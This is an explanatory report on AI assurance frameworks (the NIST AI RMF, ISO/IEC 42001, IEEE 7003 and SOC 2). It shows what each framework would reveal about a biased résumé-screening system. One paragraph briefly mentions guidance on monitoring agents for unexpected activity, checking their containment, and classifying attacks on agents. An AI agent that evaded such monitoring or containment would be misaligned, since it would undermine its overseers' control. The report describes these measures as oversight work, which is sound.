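AI systems and the attacks on them also change quickly. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI security. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. It concerns security, but a fixed list of bias tests could also become outdated, for example when a model update or a new pool of applicants changes the results.

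These are good arguments against universal thresholds, but they are weaker against thresholds for a particular use, which an expert body could revise as methods improve. Specialist regulators can supply some of the detail that NIST leaves out. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI that includes controls and a method for sorting systems into risk tiers. It calls both illustrative, so banks still have some latitude (OCC, 2026).

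The disadvantages of NIST's approach fall mainly on outsiders. Employers cannot compare two vendors that both follow the framework unless they study each vendor's tolerances and tests, and rejected applicants will probably never see either. NIST conceded in 2023 that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives. It also left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness for later, so the benefits it listed were expected rather than measured.

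### Revisions and newer work

Version 1.0 is still the current framework, but NIST is rewriting it. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* web page. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version on that page as "in progress". NIST had expected to hold a formal review by 2028.

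The main text of version 1.0 does not mention misinformation or climate change by name, though Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. The clearest target for removal is Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Measure 2.11 could remain, since an organisation can test for bias without a diversity programme, but NIST has not publicly settled the matter. For now, anyone who claims to follow the framework should name the version, particularly because some state laws reward its use.

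In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. NIST's topic page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" at the end of September.

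NIST has since supplemented version 1.0. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 suggests actions for systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including confabulation (false output that sounds confident) and harmful bias, according to the online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. Its advice is more specific than the main framework's, but users still choose which actions to take. In April 2026 NIST outlined another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* main page.

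NIST based its draft Cyber AI Profile, NIST IR 8596, on its Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF, but intends organisations to use all three together, according to KPMG (2026). Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs, even though it is voluntary. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI systems, and planned to discuss progress at a workshop in January 2026. Auditors would probably find such controls easier to test than the AI RMF's outcomes, but the controls concern security and would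 not help with the vendor's impact ratio.

Much of NIST's latest work concerns agents, which are AI systems that act on their own to reach a goal. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend, for example, monitoring agents for unexpected activity and checking containment before restarting them after an incident. A separate NIST draft (2026) classifies attacks on agents and ways to limit the damage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on more than 400 participants' views on handling AI incidents. NIST may use the report to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents.

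NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain by using AI. Common methods could eventually make claims about uplift easier to audit, though not claims about fair hiring.

NIST does not appear to have withdrawn the AI RMF or either of its profiles, or to have finalised the Cyber AI Profile. In early December 2026 the main documents stood as follows:

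| Document | Published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | January 2023 | Current, with a revision in progress |
| Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | Final |
| Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | Preliminary draft; comments closed in January 2026 |
| Critical infrastructure profile | April 2026 | Concept note |
| Key practices for incidents involving agents | October 2026 | Version 1.0, voluntary |
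| Report on the incident management workshop | November 2026 | Final |
| Classification of attacks and mitigations | November 2026 | Draft; comments due by 18 December |
| Best practices for evaluating uplift | November 2026 | Draft, open for comment |

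## ISO/IEC 42001, which certifies how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. A certification body can audit an organisation against all of these requirements and issue a certificate, whereas a company can apply the NIST framework selectively and without any outside check.

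The standard is open to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services. The hiring-software vendor could seek a certificate for how it develops and sells its system, and an employer could seek one for how it uses the system.

### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same titles and order as in other ISO management system standards. A company that already runs a security management system under ISO/IEC 27001 can therefore extend it instead of starting again. The table summarises the clauses from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which is identical to the international text.

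| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the hiring vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, the interested parties and the scope | Count applicants as interested parties, as well as employers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Make one executive answerable for the screening software |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives | Identify unequal selection rates as a risk |
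| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Train developers to test for bias |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Reassess the software before a major update |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and hold management reviews | Show the impact ratio to top management |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Find out why staff ignored a poor result |

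Clause 6 covers the decisions that matter most to applicants. The vendor first sets criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks, works out their possible consequences for itself, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria. It chooses how to treat the risks that need treatment and which controls to use. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

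As with NIST's framework, the organisation largely sets its own risk tolerance, so the vendor could choose an impact ratio of 0.65 as its threshold and leave a ratio of 0.70 untreated. But ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to have risk criteria, keep records of how it applied them and show those records to an auditor.

### Impact assessment

Clause 6 also requires an AI system impact assessment, because a company assessing its risks may think mainly of lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. The impact assessment covers the potential consequences for individuals, groups and societies, and must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A vendor of software that scores job applicants, for example, might consider what happens if recruiters reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.

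The vendor must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. It must repeat the exercise at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. However, the vendor decides whether outsiders may see the results, so applicants might never learn that it had foreseen the harm they suffered.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives more detailed guidance on these assessments. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists it among that year's additions to the ISO/IEC 42001 family. Organisations cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 42005, because it contains advice, not requirements, and they can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following it. But certification auditors are expected to know ISO/IEC 42005, so they may question an assessment that falls well short of it.

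### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data that the system uses |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
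| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Define measures for verification and validation |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Give people a way to report adverse impacts |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Ensure that people use the system as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities among partners and suppliers |
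| Total | 38 | |

None of the 38 controls mentions bias or fairness. The closest are A.5.4, which covers effects on individuals and groups, and A.6.2.4, under which an organisation defines its own tests and the criteria for using them. The vendor could therefore write a demanding bias test or a weak one, though an auditor would have grounds to object to a weak test if the vendor's own impact assessment had identified bias as a serious danger.

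An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls. It works out which controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against Annex A in case it has missed any, and adds others if necessary. It then lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each inclusion and exclusion. An employer that buys all its AI might exclude A.6.1.3, which covers processes for designing and developing systems, but its vendor could hardly justify doing so.

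Annex B explains how to implement each control, but an organisation does not have to justify departing from this guidance. The points of focus in SOC 2 are similar in this respect.

Two certified companies may therefore have quite different controls, and a buyer can best see the difference in their statements of applicability. Each certificate must identify the version of the statement it is based on, but the organisation only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so a buyer may have to ask for the statement and may not get it.

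### From application to certificate

NABCB, the Indian body that accredits certifiers, sets out the certification process in detail in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The report combines the general rules for certifying management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1) with the additions for AI in ISO/IEC 42006.

The vendor first proposes a scope, such as the development and sale of résumé-screening software. The certification body must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The vendor could probably leave out its separate chatbot, but not the team that prepares the screening software's training data.

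In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system and decide whether the vendor is ready for a full audit. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, from the certification body LRQA, lists a check on the selection of controls and, if appropriate, a site tour at this stage. The auditors also warn the vendor about any weaknesses that could count against it in stage 2.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the vendor follows its own policies and procedures by interviewing staff, watching them work and inspecting records. They examine only a sample of the evidence, and their report must say so. If the vendor wants to withhold source code or raw data, the certification body has to decide whether it can audit adequately without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the vendor grants access.

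A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. If the vendor had released a major update without repeating its impact assessment, for example, the auditors would record a nonconformity and cite their evidence. They may not suggest a cause or a solution, because that would be close to consulting. If they classify the nonconformity as major, the certification body must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to accept the vendor's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have problems to fix. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the audit.

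As with ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years and a full audit in the third. A surveillance audit must cover complaints, changes, internal audits and the response to earlier nonconformities. The certification body must suspend the certificate of a client that persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses these audits.

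The certification body's visits are a year apart, though the software may change every month. The vendor must promptly report changes that could affect its management system. The rules give examples such as new owners, new managers and major changes to processes, but they don't mention a new version of the model. The vendor itself would have to reassess the risks and impacts of a significant update, but the certification body might not hear about it until the next audit.

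### Certification bodies and accreditation

Certificates are issued by certification bodies, not by ISO or IEC, and these bodies may seek accreditation. BSI, the British Standards Institution, is accredited by ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Under NABCB's procedure, a certification body must show which of its documents deals with each rule, and assessors then mark whether it complies.

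Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through an international arrangement. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run it since 1 January 2026, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). The new organisation combines the work of the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories. UKAS describes the arrangement as a single replacement for their two separate ones.

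A certifier can also sell certificates without accreditation. Its auditors may be good, but no accreditation body has checked their competence or looked for conflicts of interest. BSI has called the market for AI certification "crowded", although as an accredited certifier it benefits when buyers worry about other certifiers.

A logo on a supplier's website is poor evidence of accreditation. IAF (2025) recommends its CertSearch database for verifying accredited certificates. A buyer can also ask the certification body, which the accreditation rules normally require to confirm a certificate's status and scope. The buyer should check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since the certification body might be accredited only for another standard, such as ISO 9001 on quality.

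### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Certifiers issued the early certificates under general rules for auditing management systems. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets additional requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). AI Governance Handbook claims that certification became credible only after this.

*ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) requires an auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The auditor must also have recent experience of auditing management systems. One year is not much preparation for judging how a company tests a complex model, but the audit team as a whole must also understand machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment. The team must also be able to trace signs of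 a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

Few people had led an audit of an AI management system when the rules appeared. For up to two years after the year of publication, team leaders may therefore count experience from three ISO/IEC 27001 audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Some people leading audits today may have learned the job in information security.

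ISO/IEC 42006 also tightens the rules on conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under another name. The general rules already bar certifiers from suggesting that a particular consultancy would make certification easier, faster or cheaper. That ban covers much of what critics dislike about packaged SOC 2 deals.

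The minimum length of an audit depends largely on how many people work on AI, including contractors and support staff. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. An AI producer, which handles a system's whole life cycle, needs 5 auditor days if it has up to 10 relevant staff and 13 if it has 126 to 175. Organisations that only use AI need 3.5 and 9 days for the same staff ranges.

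If the hiring vendor had 40 relevant staff, it would need 8.5 auditor days, or about 68 hours. Even if the auditors ignored clauses 4 to 10 and spent all their time on Annex A, they would have less than two hours for each of the 38 controls:

68 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.8 hours

That is enough time to read a policy, question the people responsible and look at some records, but rarely enough to rerun a year of bias tests. Headcount is also a crude guide to risk, since 40 people can build software that screens millions of applicants. Certification bodies are supposed to consider risk and complexity too when they set an audit's length.

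### What a certificate proves

An accredited certificate gives good reason to believe that a competent, independent body examined a sample of evidence and concluded that the organisation's AI management system, within the stated scope, met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. If the certificate is still valid, the body should also have carried out any surveillance audits that were due.

A certificate does not show that any model is accurate, fair or safe. The vendor could hold a valid certificate while its software produced an impact ratio of 0.70, provided it had assessed the problem, followed its own rules and obtained management's approval for the remaining risk. The certificate also would not show that such a result was lawful. Auditors must know the laws on AI and consider whether the management system helps the client comply with them, but according to NABCB's checklist, a certification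 audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

The audit does consider results to some extent, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the vendor has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. Repeated impact ratios of 0.70 should concern them if the vendor's objective was a ratio of at least 0.80, but might not if its objective was to run a bias test every month. A vendor that wants an easy audit therefore has a reason to set undemanding objectives, although they must be measurable where practicable and take account of applicable requirements.

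The advertising rules reflect these limits. A certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the certificate covers one. The certificate must include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A separate product certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, but the product must also meet that scheme's requirements.

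European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 too, and Slovenia published its edition in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). Adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act.

### Who holds certificates

In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an accredited certificate that it said covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. Customers of other AWS services would have to check whether the scope had grown to include those services. Customers also use Bedrock to run models from several companies, and the certificate does not cover how those companies trained their models.

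Suprema, a South Korean maker of biometric access systems, has a certificate whose scope is defined by product line. It covers the AI in the BioStation and BioEntry series and the BioStar platform, according to *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026). Lagonsin explains that the auditors examined Suprema's policies, accountability, risk controls and oversight, though the product names could easily lead a buyer to think they had tested how well the devices recognise faces.

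AI Governance Handbook also lists Anthropic, IBM Granite, UiPath and Changi Airport as certificate holders. It describes Anthropic's January 2025 certificate as the first, but AWS had announced its own two months earlier.

Some certified organisations claim far too much for their certificates. In October 2026 the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group announced that its certification would let clients "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that take months (LiveNews.co.nz, *Among the Giants*, 2026). A certificate might reasonably shorten the governance part of a review, but it gives a client no reason to skip questions about whether a particular product works, is secure or suits the client's purpose.

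Aventra also said it was one of fewer than 400 certified organisations worldwide. It gave no source for this figure, and it has an incentive to make its certificate sound rare. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 valid certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard, which is about 240 times as many if Aventra's figure is roughly right. The survey's 16 standards do not include ISO/IEC 42001.

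### Whether good management produces good systems

A certificate would still be useful to applicants if certified companies tended to build better systems, and certification could plausibly have that effect. If the vendor's staff had been filing away a ratio of 0.70 every month, a management review should bring the figure to the attention of people with the power and money to act on it. An internal audit might also reveal that nobody had acted. But managers can hold every required meeting, approve the risk each time and leave the software as it is.

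ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new to show which of these is more common, but older management system standards offer some evidence. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reports preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. Using more than two decades of data from many economies, the researchers found that a 1% increase in certifications was associated with a 0.14% reduction in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. If the same relationship held for large changes, a country that doubled its certifications would have emissions per unit of GDP about 9% lower:

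1 − 2^(−0.14) ≈ 0.09

This is encouraging, but it does not show that certification caused the reduction. A country where more companies seek certificates may also be tightening its environmental laws or moving from heavy industry into services. National figures also do not show whether the certified companies were the ones that cut their emissions. Both organisations promote standards, so they have an interest in the result. Even so, EVS acknowledges that there was previously "no clear evidence" of an effect on emissions intensity at the national scale, although ISO 14001 is thirty years old.

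The result may also carry over poorly to AI. A management system depends on measuring whether managers' decisions are working. A factory can measure its fuel use fairly well, but the hiring vendor will seldom find out whether the applicants its software rejected would have been good at the job. A more direct study would run the same independent tests on the systems of certified companies and similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. Researchers would struggle to find enough close matches, because there are perhaps a few hundred certificate holders, working on everything from door locks to language models.

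## IEEE 7003, a process for documenting and assessing bias

IEEE 7003-2024, the Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations, sets out how an organisation can look for bias in an automated system, decide what to do about it and record its reasons. The standard is almost entirely about bias, which none of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions. A company could therefore follow IEEE 7003 carefully and still sell software that is insecure or often wrong.

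IEEE approved the standard in December 2024 and published it on 24 January 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Anyone can download it free through the IEEE GET Program. According to IEEE's catalogue, it covers both "symbolic" systems, which follow explicit rules, and systems that learn from data. The hiring vendor could therefore use the standard whether its software learned from past hiring decisions or awards points for qualifications.

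### Useful and harmful bias

Under IEEE 7003, bias can be intended and useful. In IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, Christopher Clifton, vice chair of the working group that developed the standard, explains that a lender wants its credit-scoring algorithm to be biased against people who cannot repay. He says removing all bias would mean making decisions at random. Clare James, another member of the group, gives the example of a women's health app, which should be biased towards women.

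Hiring software likewise ought to favour qualified applicants. To tell this from unwanted bias, Ansgar Koene, a former chair of the group, suggests asking whether a difference in outputs traces back to differences in the input that matter for the task. The test works well if the software marks down graduates of women's colleges, but somebody still has to decide which differences matter. That is harder if the software marks down gaps in employment, which an employer may think relevant but which are common among people who have cared for children.

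The working group traces bias to three sources. Developers can choose a poor target, for example by training software to find people who resemble past hires, most of whom were men. The system may perform worse for some groups, as facial recognition often has. Users can also add their own bias. A recruiter might accept a low score that confirms a prejudice and question one that doesn't, and an auditor who tested only the software would miss this.

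The project's aims changed over time. It grew out of an ethics initiative that IEEE launched in April 2016, and took seven years, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published*. The original scope, as recorded by StandICT.eu, was to help users "certify how they worked to address and eliminate" negative bias. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018), in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, described a more modest purpose: to avoid "unintended, unjustified and inappropriately differential outcomes". On its IEEE page, the working group now refers to optimising "productive bias" as well as mitigating harmful bias. This aim is more realistic than eliminating bias but harder to audit, because an auditor cannot treat every difference between groups as a failure.

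### The process and the bias profile

The standard is built around the bias profile, a record of an organisation's decisions and evidence about bias over a system's life. The table follows the order of the standard's requirements and shows how the hiring vendor might apply them.

| Part of the process | What goes in | What the vendor does | What it might add to the bias profile |
|---|---|---|---|
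| Requirements and bias profile | The software's purpose and the jobs it will screen for | Defines the task, the context and the bias it wants | "Favour relevant experience, not either sex" |
| Stakeholder identification | The purpose and the expected applicants | Lists the people who influence the system and those it affects | Developers, recruiters and applicants, including disabled applicants |
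| Data representation | The stakeholder list and the available data | Checks whether the data represent the people affected | Numbers from each group, known gaps and reasons for exclusions |
| Risk and impact assessment | The stakeholder list and the gaps in the data | Works out how bias could harm each group and chooses responses | Rejection of qualified applicants as a risk, and who must deal with it |
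| Evaluation of design and outputs | The design, validation data and chosen measures | Tests the software and judges whether any differences are justified | An impact ratio of 0.70, its likely cause and the decision on release |
| Continuing evaluation | Live results, complaints and changes in use | Repeats the tests and revisits earlier decisions | The ratio after each update, and any correction |

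DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025) explains that the data should "sufficiently represent" all stakeholders, particularly marginalised groups. That leaves a lot of room. Suppose the vendor's test data include 30 applicants who disclosed a disability, and the software advances nine of them, or 30%. The 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points:

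1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.16

The true rate could plausibly range from 14% to 46%. If the software advances 40% of other applicants, the impact ratio could range from 0.35 to 1.15. The vendor could truthfully record that it had included disabled applicants and tested the results for them, even though the test could not distinguish a severe disadvantage from a slight advantage.

The evaluation also has to consider where and how people will use the system. IEEE's summary mentions guidelines for setting and communicating the limits within which an organisation has validated an algorithm. If the vendor has tested its software only on applicants for warehouse jobs, it should tell employers that the results may not hold for nurses. The standard also includes suggestions for managing users' expectations. For example, the vendor might warn recruiters that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance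 of success in the job.

After release, the vendor should look for two kinds of drift. In data drift the inputs change, perhaps because a new customer attracts much younger applicants. In concept drift the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, so a qualification that once predicted good performance may no longer do so. The working group wants organisations to repeat the process at regular intervals and whenever they move a system into a new context. According to IEEE, an organisation can use the resulting profile to decide whether to fix the algorithm or stop using it.

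### What the standard leaves open

IEEE 7003 does not require a particular metric, numerical threshold or test for acceptable bias. Annex D covers measuring bias, but it is "informative", meaning it gives advice rather than requirements. The vendor could use the impact ratio, compare error rates or choose another measure, and common measures of fairness can conflict. It could also accept an impact ratio of 0.70, as it could under NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and give its reasons in the bias profile.

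This follows from the working group's view of bias, since a threshold suited to hiring would make no sense for a women's health app. But two hiring vendors with the same results could both follow the standard and reach opposite decisions about release.

A complete bias profile is good evidence that a company looked for bias and explained its decisions, but it cannot show that no harmful bias remains. Koene claims more than this in Horizon Digital Economy Research's announcement, saying the standard will provide the accountability "to show algorithms are developed and applied without issues of negative bias".

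### What an auditor could check

An auditor could check objectively that the vendor carried out each part of the process and recorded it. File histories would show whether staff wrote the entries as they went along or all in the week before the audit. The auditor could also recalculate the impact ratio from the application log and confirm that the vendor tested the version it sold.

The quality of the work is harder to judge. One auditor might accept a sample of 30 disabled applicants as the best available, while another might think it too small to support a release. They might also disagree about whether the stakeholder list is complete, whether differences in applicants' experience explain a gap in selection rates, or whether a yearly check is frequent enough. As with NIST's framework, an auditor and client could agree on stricter criteria, such as a minimum sample size for each group.

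Even so, the bias profile would help an auditor considerably. If the vendor's staff had recorded a ratio of 0.70 every month without acting on it, the profile should either include their reason or be visibly missing one. Applicants would benefit less directly, since they may never see the profile. DLA Piper describes communicating with users and regulators about a system's purpose, limitations and acceptable use, which a vendor could do without publishing the whole record.

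### ISO/IEC TS 12791

ISO/IEC's technical specification *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) is firmer about testing but covers fewer systems. It applies only to machine learning that sorts cases into classes, such as "advance" and "reject", or predicts a number, such as a score. Before evaluating a system, the organisation must set tolerances for "functional correctness", meaning how well the system gives correct results. It must justify its acceptance criteria, make them testable and, where they concern outputs, state them as numbers. If correctness differs between groups, it must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. An auditor could therefore object if the vendor had picked its limits after seeing the results. But the vendor still chooses the limits, and a gap in selection rates is not necessarily a gap in correctness, so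 the vendor might not have to disclose the ratio of 0.70. The European standards organisations have also adopted the specification (CEN-CENELEC, 2024).

### Certification and CertifAIEd

In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine in 2017, Koene expected "certification under this standard" to let companies show users and regulators that they had followed best practice. The standard's official purpose still includes "certification-oriented processes", but no body appears to offer certification to IEEE 7003 itself. A consultant could assess a company against it, but the certificate would carry only the consultant's authority.

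IEEE runs an AI ethics certification programme, CertifAIEd, which has its own criteria. IEEE (2022) published its bias criteria for CertifAIEd more than two years before IEEE 7003, with a notice that the document is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". Some people worked on both projects, including Koene, who chaired the CertifAIEd group on bias, and Gerlinde Weger, who now chairs the IEEE 7003 working group.

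CertifAIEd and IEEE 7003 also share the term "bias profile", but seem to use it differently. In CertifAIEd it means the pattern of bias in a system, which the organisation must keep acceptable, whereas in IEEE 7003 it is a record. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes a "Data Bias Profile" for documenting biases in data quantitatively. Buyers should therefore ask which kind of bias profile a vendor has.

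For IEEE's product certification, a company and IEEE-authorised experts first agree on the scope. They then assess the system's ethical risks to determine which criteria apply, and evaluate it against them. If it conforms, IEEE issues a mark. The bias criteria cover seven goals, and the required evidence includes:

- the documented purpose of any protected characteristics the system uses, such as race or sex
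- results of local tests when the system moves to a new context
- triggers for intervention, with a justification for the chosen bias thresholds
- a log of users' complaints
- records of performance before and after a correction.

Assessors score most goals from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually enough to pass. Systems with a greater potential impact must meet more requirements, and those likely to harm people's health, safety or welfare must meet them all. The hiring software would probably fall into this last group. The criteria also forbid an organisation from using intellectual property as an excuse to block investigations into bias, which would help an auditor whose client refused to share its code.

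CertifAIEd therefore comes closer than IEEE 7003 to a pass or fail verdict on a particular system. But the organisation still proposes and justifies its own bias thresholds, so a lax threshold might pass if the assessor found the justification convincing. The published specification also covers only the top level of a three-level set of criteria, which makes it hard for outsiders to know exactly what an assessor examined.

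The mark does not have to cover bias. The programme has separate criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and a company can choose any subset of them, according to an IEEE article about a pilot in Vienna. An employer should check that the vendor's certificate includes the bias criteria.

IEEE also offers a lighter option. Individual assessors can pay IEEE $999 a year to use an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo, and the company they assess pays $499 a year for each entry in a product registry. IEEE describes the work as a "basic review" and states that it does not meet the requirements for certification, but the names are so similar that a hurried buyer could easily confuse the two.

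### Evidence of adoption

CertifAIEd has had some uptake, but this doesn't show that anyone uses IEEE 7003. By November 2024, CertifAIEd had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, according to the IEEE Standards Association, and Vienna was the first city to earn the mark, according to IEEE's European site.

Most of the evidence for IEEE 7003 itself comes from companies that sell related products or services. Modulos' *Contributing to IEEE on Algorithmic Bias* (2026) says that the company's governance software supports the standard, which a member of its advisory board helped to write. DLA Piper offers to help clients create bias profiles. Neither company names an organisation that has adopted the standard. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a resource for AI auditors, includes the standard in its references, which shows only that people in the field know about it.

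Companies in Europe may soon have more reason to follow prEN 18283, a draft European standard on bias, than IEEE 7003. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, it will help determine how companies test AI systems for bias under the EU's AI Act and what counts as fair.

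## One hiring system judged under all four documents

Suppose the hiring vendor takes its résumé-screening software through SOC 2, the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE 7003 in the same year. The monthly bias tests still show an impact ratio of 0.70. In March the chief executive signs a note accepting the gap while developers look for its cause, and they are still looking in December.

### What each assessor would ask for

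For SOC 2, the vendor orders a Type 2 report on the security category. The accountant asks for the system description, the management assertion, a list of controls, and evidence that staff followed them. Some of this evidence may concern AI. Schellman's *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024) recommends controls on access to AI systems (CC6), changes to them (CC8.1) and AI suppliers (CC9.2). The accountant might therefore sample the year's model updates and check that someone approved each one before release.

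None of this involves the impact ratio, and the accountant may never see it. The ratio could affect the opinion if the vendor had included the processing integrity category and promised customers a ratio of at least 0.80. But companies rarely include that category, according to Schellman, which sells both SOC 2 examinations and ISO/IEC 42001 certification. If the vendor has promised nothing about fairness, the ratio would not affect the opinion. When the examination ends, the vendor receives the usual restricted report.

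The vendor could also order what Schellman calls a SOC 2+ report, in which the accountant tests another framework's controls as well. If the vendor added the 38 controls from Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, readers would learn whether it had assessed the software's impact on applicants. They still would not learn whether the ratio was acceptable, because none of the 38 controls sets a minimum.

The vendor could pass or fail an assessment under the NIST framework, depending on the criteria chosen. At 0.70, it would fail if the criteria included a minimum of 0.80, but not if they required only a documented evaluation. The assessor, who may be the vendor's own employee, would probably ask for the vendor's risk tolerance, its test plan, the monthly results and the chief executive's note. The vendor receives whatever it paid for, perhaps a consultant's letter or an accountant's opinion, and nothing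 from NIST.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor asks for the vendor's risk criteria, impact assessment, statement of applicability, internal audit results and minutes of management reviews. The chief executive's note helps the vendor because it records management's acceptance of the remaining risk. The ratio would count against the vendor only if it fell below a limit the vendor had set and then ignored. Even then, the vendor could receive its certificate if the auditor classed the problem as minor.

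Under IEEE 7003, an assessor would check the bias profile for the vendor's reasons for continuing to sell the software. The assessor would fault the vendor for giving no explanation, but not for the figure alone. After nine months, "we are still looking for the cause" is a weak explanation, which one assessor might accept and another reject. The vendor would end up with a profile it wrote itself and perhaps a consultant's opinion of it.

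### Three years at 0.70

The vendor could get a clean SOC 2 report every year and keep its ISO certificate for the full three years while the chief executive renews the note each March. A diligent certification auditor would probably ask harder questions each time about what the developers had tried, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify a ratio at which a vendor loses its certificate.

If 10,000 people from the second group applied each month, 360,000 would apply over the three years. The software would advance 28% of them, when a ratio of 0.80 would require 32%. The difference is 14,400 people:

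360,000 × (0.32 − 0.28) = 14,400

Suppose a competitor's software has a ratio of 0.95, but its staff left dozens of former employees' accounts active and never held a management review. Its accountant might well qualify the SOC 2 opinion, and a certification body would probably withhold the certificate until the competitor fixed these problems. An employer comparing the two companies' documents would prefer the vendor with the ratio of 0.70. The employer would have good reason to trust that vendor more with applicants' data, but that vendor's software has a much larger gap in selection rates.

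| | SOC 2 | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE 7003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Controls, in up to five categories | Management of AI risks | AI management system | Handling of bias |
| Unit assessed | A defined system or service | Whatever the organisation chooses | An organisation or part of one | An algorithmic system over its life |
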